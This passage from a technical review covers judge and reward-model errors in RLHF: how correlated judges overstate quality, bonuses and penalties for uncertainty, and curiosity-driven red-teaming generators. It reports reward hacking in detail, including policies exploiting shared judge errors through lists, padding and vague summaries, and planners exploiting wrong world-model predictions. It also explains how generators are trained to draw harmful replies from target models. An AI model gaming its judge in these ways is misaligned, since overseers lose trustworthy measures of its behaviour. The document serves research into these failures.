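When the correlation between the judges' errors rises from 0 to 0.5, the expected overstatement more than doubles. Disagreement halves, so someone watching only the scores would conclude that the judges had become more reliable. Adding judges doesn't help much, because even an unlimited number of them with a correlation of 0.5 would leave a variance of 0.5 in their average error and a bound of 2.15 on the expected overstatement.

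The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, $K$. Increasing $K$ from 100 to 10,000 doubles $\log K$, so the bound rises by a factor of only $\sqrt 2$. Halving $v$ would offset that increase.

### Tests on real judges

Afrin and Shihab first had two reward models score answers from a small language model, and measured the two reward models' errors against a stronger reward model. The largest error among the candidates averaged 0.17 with two candidates and 1.02 with 32. The bound was 0.98 and 2.20 respectively, so it held but was a poor estimate of the actual error.

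A second test used up to four judges from three model families. With 32 candidates, going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The shortfall from the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four judges were equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones. The panels differed in which judges they contained as well as how many, so this test can't separate the effect of adding judges from the effect of changing them.

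A third test corrected that by trying all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges on school mathematics problems, where the program could check the final answer. Compared with single judges, the full panel lowered the overstatement by 0.107 and picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often. None of five more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked correct answers reliably more often than the plain average. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, while a perfect selector would have managed about 37%. The language model that wrote the answers got only about 3% right, so the figures may differ for a stronger one.

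### Why agreement can't certify the judges

Suppose half of a policy's answers are plain and half are flattering, and every judge gives the plain ones 6 and the flattering ones 7. These scores may be correct. But if the plain answers deserve 7 and the flattering ones 6, every judge makes an error of −1 on plain answers and +1 on flattering ones. The scores are the same and the errors average zero in both cases, but in the second case, selecting by score picks the worse answer every time.

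Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example. Take any function $h$ of the response that averages zero over the candidates. Add $h$ to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h .$$

Each judge's score stays the same, because $q' + e_j' = q + e_j$, and so does anything calculated from the scores, including the judges' disagreement. Analyzing the scores alone therefore cannot show how large the shared error is, however many judges there are. Estimating it requires either an outside measurement of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

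An outside reference has errors too. If the reference measures quality with an independent error of variance $\tau^2$, comparing the judges with it adds $\tau^2$ to the apparent variance of their average error. The reference's own mistakes then look exactly like a mistake that all the judges share. Two references with independent errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ solve this, because the covariance between the two sets of measured errors is

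$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\; \bar e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e).$$

In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, estimates from a single reference reached 1.626, while estimates from two references stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

Finding two such references for a real task is hard. Two held-out reward models from different families agreed moderately on the mathematics problems (a rank correlation of 0.42) but tended to rank answers in opposite orders on open-ended prompts (−0.21). On the mathematics problems, where checking the final answer provided one exact reference, Afrin and Shihab also tried to compute a guaranteed limit on the selected error. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the range of the scale, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

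More modest uses of outside labels need less data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used 100 human-labelled examples to decide how to combine a panel's votes. The labels led them to choose a plain majority vote on each of eight collections of factual claims.

### Using disagreement to choose training data

In query by committee, the older method behind the disagreement bonus, people label the comparisons on which reward models disagree most. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They made an ensemble by fine-tuning copies of one language model, each with a new random final layer and its own sample of the data. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one with the highest variance across the ensemble. After 4,096 labels, the reward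 models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better.

To find out why, they trained a model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth. The ensemble's variance was only weakly correlated with its error (rank correlation at most 0.36). They suspected the copies were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. Similar methods had worked in many simulated robot tasks and Atari games, where the reward models did not start from a shared language model.

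That result is from 2022, and later work has not settled the question. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained language models on prompts with high judge disagreement and found an average advantage of 0.023 points over random prompts, but with only three training runs, the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice with a rule based on the policy's own uncertainty, using newer models, and found that random choice was hard to beat. But *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a new uncertainty-based rule consistently beat existing methods, both in the accuracy of the reward model and in best-of-$K$ selection. The choice of rule evidently matters, so Gleave and Irving's result doesn't rule out every use of uncertainty.

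### Errors that survive an ensemble

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether more varied judges would protect against over-optimisation. They pretrained the same language model five times from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but once a policy had trained against one of them, they ranked its answers differently, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, by Eisenstein et al., reports a similar effect for best-of-$K$ selection, which favoured answers on which the reward models were more likely to disagree.

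Averaging the scores of five reward models from separate pretraining runs led to better selections than using a single model. An evaluator preferred the summary this ensemble selected from many candidates to the original policy's summary 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose models shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model.

Five kinds of reward hacking survived even in the more varied ensembles. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. Policies trained on summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied more of the source text. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits.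 Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extended the same pattern in the same wrong direction when scoring answers far from the training data.

Disagreement therefore caught some of the errors that optimisation found, but not these. (Lowering the reward where judges disagree, which a later section discusses, has the same blind spot.)

The reward models in those experiments had at most three billion parameters and shared a design and a dataset. Several studies in 2026 found that modern judges from different companies also tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Hossain and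 colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The table uses the formula above to convert the average error correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from 5 open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
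| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 open-weight judges | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three strongest judges were right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker judges from other families made the panel more independent but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. A panel chosen only for accuracy can be nearly as exposed to shared errors as a single judge.

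Adding more judges to a panel soon stops helping. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the spread of answers from 32 models with the spread among human annotators. On three tasks, the panel reproduced the human spread about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. Averaging across the panel left between 34% and 44% of the variance in the models' errors, but would have left only about 3% if the errors had been uncorrelated.

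These three studies measured errors on fixed sets of items. None of them trained a policy against its panel, so they show that shared errors are common but don't measure how quickly a policy would find them during training.

### Policies trained inside a simulator

The same selection happens when a policy practises inside a learned world model and earns reward for success there. The policy benefits whenever the world model predicts a success that wouldn't happen in reality. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot arm whose planner relied on grasps that missed the cube, because the frozen world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. Retraining the world model on the real failures, and then the planner on the corrected model, raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. *WoVR*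 (2026) and *HaWMPO* (2026) report the same problem in robots controlled by models that combine vision and language. WoVR reduces it by starting the imagined sequences close to the decisive moments, so that errors have fewer steps in which to build up. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed world model fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. It proves that, when the set of possible policies is large enough, essentially every world model that doesn't already rank all the policies correctly is exploitable. The proof doesn't show that training will find the wrong ranking, and the paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out large reversals.

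## Should a policy be rewarded or penalised where its judge is uncertain?

Exploration methods raise the reward where a predictor is uncertain. The errors that best-of-$K$ selection finds suggest doing the opposite, since a response with an uncertain score can win simply because the judge overrated it. The two approaches differ only in a sign:

$$\tilde r(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) \pm \lambda\, u(x,a).$$

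Here $\hat r$ is the judge's estimated reward for response $a$ to prompt $x$, $u$ measures how uncertain that estimate is, and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. The plus sign gives optimism and the minus sign pessimism. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists the pessimistic version as one remedy for reward hacking.

Suppose a judge estimates a familiar answer at 6 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and an unusual answer at 5 with an uncertainty of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the optimistic rewards are 6.5 and 8, so the policy learns to write the unusual answer. If a person then gives that answer a 3, the judge learns from the grade and the answer no longer gets the higher reward. Without the grade, the policy keeps writing a bad answer. The pessimistic rewards are 5.5 and 2, so the policy avoids the unusual answer, even if it deserves a 9.

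Optimism therefore makes sense when trustworthy labels arrive before the policy's behaviour matters, and pessimism when they don't. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) describes one method that is optimistic when people keep labelling new responses and pessimistic when the data are fixed.

### Where the two signs come from

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both a bonus and a penalty for uncertainty from the usual objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model, typically the policy before this stage of training. The policy that maximises it gives each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$.

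If the judge supplies a range of possible rewards instead of one number, the simplest step is to average $e^{r/\beta}$ over that range. High rewards raise this average more than equally low rewards reduce it, so uncertainty makes a response more likely. For the minus sign, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can replace the judge's range with a worse one, but pays a cost for moving away from it. The two effective rewards are

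$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big], \qquad \tilde r_{\text{pess}} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, these become exactly $\mu \pm \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so the uncertainty $u$ is the variance and $\lambda$ is $1/(2\beta)$. The adversary's $\beta$ does not have to equal the policy's. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal only for simplicity.

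### Optimism while labels keep arriving

Online preference training repeats a cycle in which the policy writes two responses to a prompt, a person picks the better one, the judge trains on that choice, and the policy trains against the updated judge. Without a bonus, new kinds of response appear only by chance. If the policy writes one excellent kind of response once in a million attempts, 100,000 comparisons will probably not include it.

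Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, summarise how several earlier methods add optimism. In each round, these methods choose a new reward function by

$$r_{t+1} = \arg\max_r \Big\{ -\ell(r, D_t) + \alpha \max_\pi J(r,\pi) \Big\}.$$

The term $\ell(r, D_t)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the choices collected so far, $J(r,\pi)$ is the expected reward minus the divergence penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. The second term favours reward functions under which some policy could achieve a high $J$. Raising the reward of a response that people have often compared worsens the fit, while raising the reward of an untested one barely changes it. The method is meant to overestimate uncertain responses so that the policy writes them, people label them, and the next round corrects the overestimate.

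Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, calculate the bonus explicitly. They consider every pair of candidate reward functions. For two responses to the same prompt, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the reward gaps that the two functions assign. The uncertainty about a new pair of responses is

$$U = \sup \frac{\Delta_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\xi + \sum_i \Delta_i^2}},$$

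where the sum runs over the pairs already labelled and $\xi$ is a positive constant. $U$ is large if two candidate functions agree about all the old pairs but disagree about the new one, as in query by committee. The bonus is proportional to $U$, with a cap of 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the policy's total shortfall from the best policy then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof assumes a finite set of candidates that includes the true reward function. Calculating $U$ every round takes a lot of computation, so they also propose a second algorithm that avoids it.

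### Which comparisons teach the judge most?

The number of labels needed also depends on what people compare each response with. Preference training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which response $a$ beats $a'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(a'))})$. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 8, and people compare each with a weak response whose reward is 0. The first wins 99.3% of the time and the second 99.97%, so it takes many labels to find out which is better. Compared with a response whose reward is 5, they would win 50% and 95% of the time, so fewer labels would be needed.

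Because of this effect, the guarantees for earlier methods required a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, $R_{\max}$. Chen and colleagues base the bonus on the predicted chance of beating an opponent instead of on the reward itself, and they periodically replace the opponent with the improved policy. For a linear preference model, they prove that the number of labels needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows roughly as $R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$. This removes the exponential growth, but a seventh power still grows quickly, so the result doesn't guarantee that training will need few labels.

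They then trained a language model with eight billion parameters for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human labellers. The same reward model scored the trained policy's answers above the starting model's 73.3% of the time, compared with 73.0% for an earlier optimistic method and 72.4% without a bonus. The gaps were wider on AlpacaEval 2, a public test with a different evaluator and a correction for length, where the scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1. Answers on that test were about 4% longer than without the bonus. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a simplification in the bonus, which lowers the probability of the opponent's responses and so indirectly encourages longer ones.

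### A bonus that has no effect

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the objective with $\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$ can fail to produce any optimism. The reason is easy to see from the formula for the best policy. Any reward function that leads to a policy $\pi$ has the form

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} + c(x),$$

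where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. When this is substituted into $J$, the logarithms cancel and the bonus is just the average of $c(x)$. Training can increase the bonus by giving every response to a prompt the same extra reward, which changes neither the predicted human choices nor the policy. The same policies are therefore optimal with and without the bonus.

Other measures of the distance between the policy and the reference model can make the problem worse. If the divergence is reversed (the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence), the bonus becomes the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's responses. This bonus discourages exploration because it is largest when the policy copies the reference model exactly.

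Li and colleagues note that earlier methods often worked anyway, because their programs optimised approximations of this objective. Two of them in effect reward the policy for giving less probability to responses that the reference model writes. The proposed repair, the General Exploratory Bonus, makes this deliberate by adding a term that counteracts the pull towards the reference model. In its simplest form, the bonus is

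$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi(a\mid x)\big].$$

In practice, the program applies it only to the rejected response in each pair, so that it doesn't make preferred responses less likely.

The table shows how often each trained model beat its own starting point, using the standard divergence. All the methods train the policy directly on the preference pairs and use the formula for $r$ above instead of a separate judge.

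| Method | Mistral model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Original bonus, without approximations | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Three earlier practical methods | 77.6–79.7% | 71.6–74.2% |
| Repaired bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The original bonus made no difference, as the proof implies, and the repair added between one and three points. The improvement was larger on mathematics problems that the starting model rarely solved. There, the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to between 61.9% and 62.8%, averaged over three benchmarks. A program checked the answers in that experiment, so the labels were much more reliable than a learned judge's. Good answers were also rare enough for exploration to matter.

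The proof and the repair both define optimism by how rarely earlier policies wrote a response, and use the reference model to estimate this. Rarity doesn't directly measure the judge's uncertainty, because it doesn't determine how hard a response is to grade.

### Collecting labels without paying for uncertainty

Uncertainty can also guide which responses people label, without affecting the policy's reward. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built such a system at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses. A hundred small networks attached to the judge predict which response in each possible pair a person would prefer, and the program requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most. The policy then trains on the judge's main estimate, with no bonus for disagreement among the networks.

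With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. A version that chose pairs at random but still updated the judge and policy as labels arrived also clearly beat ordinary training, so some of the gain came from this updating. The labels came from a larger reward model that simulated human choices. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they got this figure by extending a fitted curve well beyond their data.

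The result contrasts with Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that choosing comparisons by ensemble variance was no better than choosing at random. One difference is that the new system keeps labelling fresh responses from the improving policy. Another is that each of its hundred networks includes a fixed random part, which helps to preserve disagreement where data are scarce. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) finds that, for training on a fixed dataset, labels help most in situations that a good policy is likely to reach and where the judge is uncertain.

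### Penalising disagreement between judges

Penalising the policy for uncertainty makes sense when the judge is frozen, because no new labels will correct the judge's overestimates. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, each with a different random initialisation of its final layer. They tested three ways of combining the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

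In best-of-$K$ selection from up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small divergence penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented over-optimisation without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which held back the policy's improvement.

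All three rules are special cases of Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic formula. Suppose eight of ten judges score a response 8 and the other two score it 2, so the average is 6.8 and the variance is 5.76. With $\beta = 10$, the exact formula gives about 6.5, close to the average. With $\beta = 1$, it gives 3.6, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score, 2. The variance rule is only an approximation here because the scores don't follow a normal distribution. At $\beta = 0.5$, it gives 1.0, below every judge's score, while the exact formula gives 2.8.

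A small ensemble gives an unreliable estimate of the variance. With five judges and normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical relative error is about 71%. A penalty for disagreement also does nothing about errors that all the judges share.

Other methods measure uncertainty differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises reward that comes from features uncommon in the starting policy's responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward in proportion to both the uncertainty in the model's estimates and the uncertainty in the human preferences behind them.

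### Caution, or curiosity with the sign reversed

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn the error signal behind exploration bonuses into a penalty. Their method, which they call caution, needs only one judge:

1. The policy writes responses to a set of training problems. Nobody has to mark them as right or wrong.
2. A small network $P$ learns to copy the judge's internal features $T$ on these responses. The features are the numbers computed in one of the judge's middle layers.
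3. For a new problem, the policy writes many candidates, and the program gives each one the score
$$\hat r(x,a) - \lambda \lVert P(x,a) - T(x,a)\rVert^2 .$$
4. It selects the candidate with the highest score.

Unlike the predictor in random network distillation (RND), the copying network stays fixed after initial training, so an unusual response keeps its high error no matter how often the policy writes it. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the response with the judge.

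Yu and colleagues trained the copying network only on responses to grade-school mathematics problems. They then tested it on new grade-school problems, on harder mathematics, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy when selecting from 512 candidates, with the best accuracy at any number of candidates in brackets.

| Selection by | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics | BigBench-Hard |
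|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Judge and penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On grade-school problems, penalising uncertainty removed most of the decline caused by selecting from too many candidates. On the two harder sets, ignoring the judge worked better than combining its score with the penalty, because the judge's preferences had become actively misleading and the penalty only partly offset them.

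Part of the gain in accuracy comes from formatting, so it overstates how well the penalty detects bad reasoning. The prompt specified a format for the final number, and some candidates that reached the right number did not follow it. The penalty favours responses that resemble the policy's typical ones, which usually follow the format. In one example, the judge ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short correct answer from 976th to first.

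Copying the judge's features more accurately did not improve the penalty. Small copying networks had roughly twice the error of full-sized ones on the training task, but using them gave a final accuracy of 81.3% to 82.2%, compared with 78.4% to 80.2% for the larger networks. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also copied the features of unusual responses well, so their errors no longer distinguished those responses from ordinary ones.

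### Replacing the judge's features with a random network

Yu and colleagues also tested whether any measure of novelty would work. They replaced the judge's features with the outputs of a randomly initialised network, as in ordinary RND, and varied the weight of the penalty. Here, a weight of 0 means the judge alone and a weight of 1 means the penalty alone. Each cell gives the accuracy with 512 candidates, with the best accuracy for any number of candidates again in brackets.

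| Weight of the penalty | Judge's features | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% (78.9%) | 71.2% (78.9%) |
| 0.2 | 72.5% (79.5%) | 71.3% (78.7%) |
| 0.4 | 76.0% (80.3%) | 72.1% (78.5%) |
| 0.6 | 80.2% (81.5%) | 73.1% (78.4%) |
| 0.8 | 81.0% (82.1%) | 74.9% (78.1%) |
| 1 | 79.8% (81.3%) | 72.9% (77.0%) |

At its best, the random network raised accuracy with 512 candidates by 3.7 points, compared with 9.8 points for the judge's own features. At every weight, it also slightly lowered the peak accuracy across all numbers of candidates. Generic novelty thus only partly tracked this judge's mistakes, since many responses were scored as unusual but judged correctly, or the reverse.

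This also matters when uncertainty is rewarded. A bonus for generic novelty would lead a policy to some of this judge's weak points, but less directly than a bonus calculated from the judge's own features. The experiment tested only selection by one judge on one kind of problem, without training against either signal, so the size of the difference could change in other settings.

### The cost of pessimism

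A penalty for unfamiliar responses also lowers the reward for good ones. An original solution to a mathematics problem may differ from the policy's usual attempts as much as padded nonsense does, and the copying error doesn't show which is which. Coste and colleagues warn that taking the lowest score in an ensemble can reduce performance for a similar reason, since a good response gets a low score if even one judge scores it too low.

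Yu and colleagues' theoretical argument for caution leaves out this drawback. They represent each response as a list of numbers and assume that the judge is exactly right about the familiar directions in that space but can be wrong about the rest. As the number of candidates grows, the relative shortfall from the best candidate goes to zero under cautious selection but stays above zero when selecting by the judge's score alone. But the proof also assumes that true quality depends only on the familiar directions, so in this model an unusual feature can never make a response better, and penalising it loses nothing.

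Pessimism also tends to keep the judge uncertain. If the policy avoids unusual responses, people rarely label them, so the judge doesn't learn that some are good. For a system that will keep learning, losing this information can be worse than a few bad answers during testing.

### Labels have to arrive in time and be right

Rewarding a policy where its judge is uncertain also has drawbacks when labels arrive slowly. Chen and colleagues trained in three rounds, as did Li and colleagues, so each policy optimised against inflated rewards for a whole round before new labels could correct them. Asghari and colleagues updated the judge after every 64 prompts. With a longer wait between updates, training can move the policy further towards a response that only looks promising.

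Labels also don't help if the labeller makes the same mistake as the judge. Suppose both overrate confident but false answers. An optimistic policy tries such an answer and the labeller approves it. The judge's uncertainty then falls, which removes the bonus as intended, but its score for the answer stays too high. All three of these research groups used a learned reward model to label responses in their main experiments, so their results don't show how optimism performs when human labellers are hard to satisfy or easily fooled.

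The choice also depends on how much harm a bad response can do before anyone labels it. A poor essay written during a test uses up one label, but an agent that deletes a customer's files has already done the damage. One system can therefore reward uncertainty when it collects labels in a safe setting and penalise it when it chooses what to show or do for real users.

### Prediction error as an alarm

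A moving robot usually can't wait for a label or compare hundreds of candidates, but it can stop. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) keep a robot's world model running after training and use its error to detect unfamiliar situations. At each step, the model predicts the next 16 observations. After those steps, the program averages the absolute differences between the predictions and the sensor readings. An error above a threshold could trigger an emergency stop.

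The method relies on the world model and the policy having learned from the same experience, so a situation unfamiliar to one is probably unfamiliar to the other. In a simulation, the researchers increased gravity by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure fell repeatedly, and the prediction error rose with each fall. They also flew a real 600-gram quadcopter around a one-metre square and hit it with a broomstick, which produced a clear peak in the error.

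A third test shows how hard it can be to choose a threshold. A simulated arm picked up a ball and held it, and the researchers then tripled a gear ratio in its elbow to imitate a defect. The error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But it had already reached about 1.5 in the same run, while the arm was picking up the ball normally. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the defect would have stopped the healthy robot first. Some other changes were too small to distinguish from noise in the average error, but they often showed up in individual sensor readings.

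Domberg and Schildbach tested detection but not the emergency stop, and they stress that a large error doesn't necessarily mean danger. For example, an error in predicting a car's sideways movement may matter more than an equal error in predicting its forward movement, because the car can't correct sideways movement directly. They suggest that future work could feed the errors back to the policy and train it to respond to them. In their experiments, the alarm didn't affect training, so the policy couldn't learn to avoid setting it off.

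## What do red-teaming generators learn when failures are rewarded?

The robot's alarm had no effect on training, whereas a red-teaming generator trains directly on another model's failures.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, a benchmark for comparing such generators, set out the usual training loop:

1. The generator receives an instruction $z$ and writes a prompt $x$.
2. The target model answers the prompt with a reply $y$.
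3. A judge gives the reply a harm score $R(y)$.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the generator so that prompts with high scores become more likely.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the basic objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid z)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid z)\big)\Big],$$

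where $\pi$ is the generator and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an ordinary language model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from ordinary text. Without it, the generator could end up writing gibberish that happens to produce high scores.

### Two models can fail

A harmless reply that the judge wrongly flags earns the generator the same reward as a real failure, so the mix of the two depends on both models. Suppose the target gives a harmful reply to a share $h$ of the generator's prompts. The judge recognises a share $t$ of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The chance that a prompt earns a reward is then

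$$h\,t + (1-h)\,f .$$

Suppose a judge flags 90% of real failures ($t = 0.9$) and 5% of harmless responses ($f = 0.05$). If the target misbehaves half the time, 45% of all responses are correctly flagged and 2.5% are wrongly flagged, so about 5% of the rewards come from the judge's mistakes. If developers then make the target robust enough to misbehave only 2% of the time, those figures become 1.8% and 4.9%, and about 73% of the rewards come from the judge's mistakes, even though its error rates haven't changed.

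The generator can increase its reward by increasing either term. Increasing the second term selects for judge error, as best-of-$K$ does, except that the generator affects the judge only through the target's reply.

### Why training settles on a few prompts

The basic objective is to maximize the average score, regardless of how many different failures the generator finds. A generator that repeats one successful prompt a thousand times does as well as one that finds a thousand different successful prompts.

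The drift penalty doesn't solve this. The objective has the same form as in RLHF, so the best policy again gives each prompt a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid z)\,e^{\bar R(x)/\beta}$, where $\bar R(x)$ is the prompt's average score. Suppose two prompts are equally likely under the ordinary model and have average scores of 0.9 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy writes the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as often. With $\beta = 1$, it writes them almost equally often, but it writes the higher-scoring one only about 2.5 times as often as a zero-scoring prompt that is equally likely under the ordinary model, so most of its output will be harmless. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, raising $\beta$ likewise made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no value they tried gave both variety and effectiveness.

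Even when many prompts would work equally well, a generator tends to settle on the ones it finds first, because each success makes it more likely to produce the same prompt again. Several recent systems use GRPO, which compares attempts at the same goal. If every attempt succeeds, none scores above the average, so the reward doesn't change the generator's behavior or encourage it to try new prompts.

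The target is also usually frozen, so unlike the maze robot's bonus, the reward for a successful prompt doesn't run out unless the designers arrange for it to.

### Rewarding prompts for being new

Hong and colleagues added two kinds of bonus to the objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x\mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

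The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts that the generator was unlikely to write and so makes its output more random. Randomness alone doesn't stop a generator from choosing at random among a few old prompts, so the $B_i$ terms reward novelty. One is lower when a prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts. The other compares meanings. A separate network $\phi$ turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the bonus is

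$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ contains all the prompts written so far in training. A repeated prompt therefore earns a smaller bonus.

The generator was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, and a hate-speech classifier scored the target's replies. The bonuses made the prompts much more varied when the target had to continue film reviews, without reducing the share of replies classified as toxic. They increased both the variety of prompts and the share of toxic replies when the target had to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped more in the second task because successful prompts were harder to find.

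Simpler ways to increase variety were less effective. Sampling the generator's words more randomly made the prompts more varied, but far less than the full method did, even at a high setting. The entropy bonus by itself slightly increased the variety of meanings but didn't reduce the overlap in wording. Rewarding variety in the target's replies didn't make the prompts as varied as the full method did, because old prompts can still produce varied replies.

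Hong and colleagues describe their method as curiosity-driven exploration, but its novelty terms measure text similarity rather than prediction error. No model predicts the target's replies, so the generator gets no bonus for eliciting an unexpected one. The bonus is closer to one based on visit counts. A harmless prompt on a new subject gets the same novelty bonus as an equally unusual prompt that exposes a new weakness.

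As Zheng and colleagues point out, novelty rewards of this kind don't depend on the judge, so a judge's mistakes can't inflate them. A wider search can still find more of those mistakes. In the best-known result of the 2024 experiments, the generator found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from a LLaMA 2 chat model, although its developers had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. Hong and colleagues print four of these replies, with toxicity probabilities between 51% and 94%. All four are polite, and mostly say that the question makes no sense or that the request is impossible. They look like classifier errors, so 196 is the number of prompts whose replies were flagged, not the number of confirmed failures by the target.

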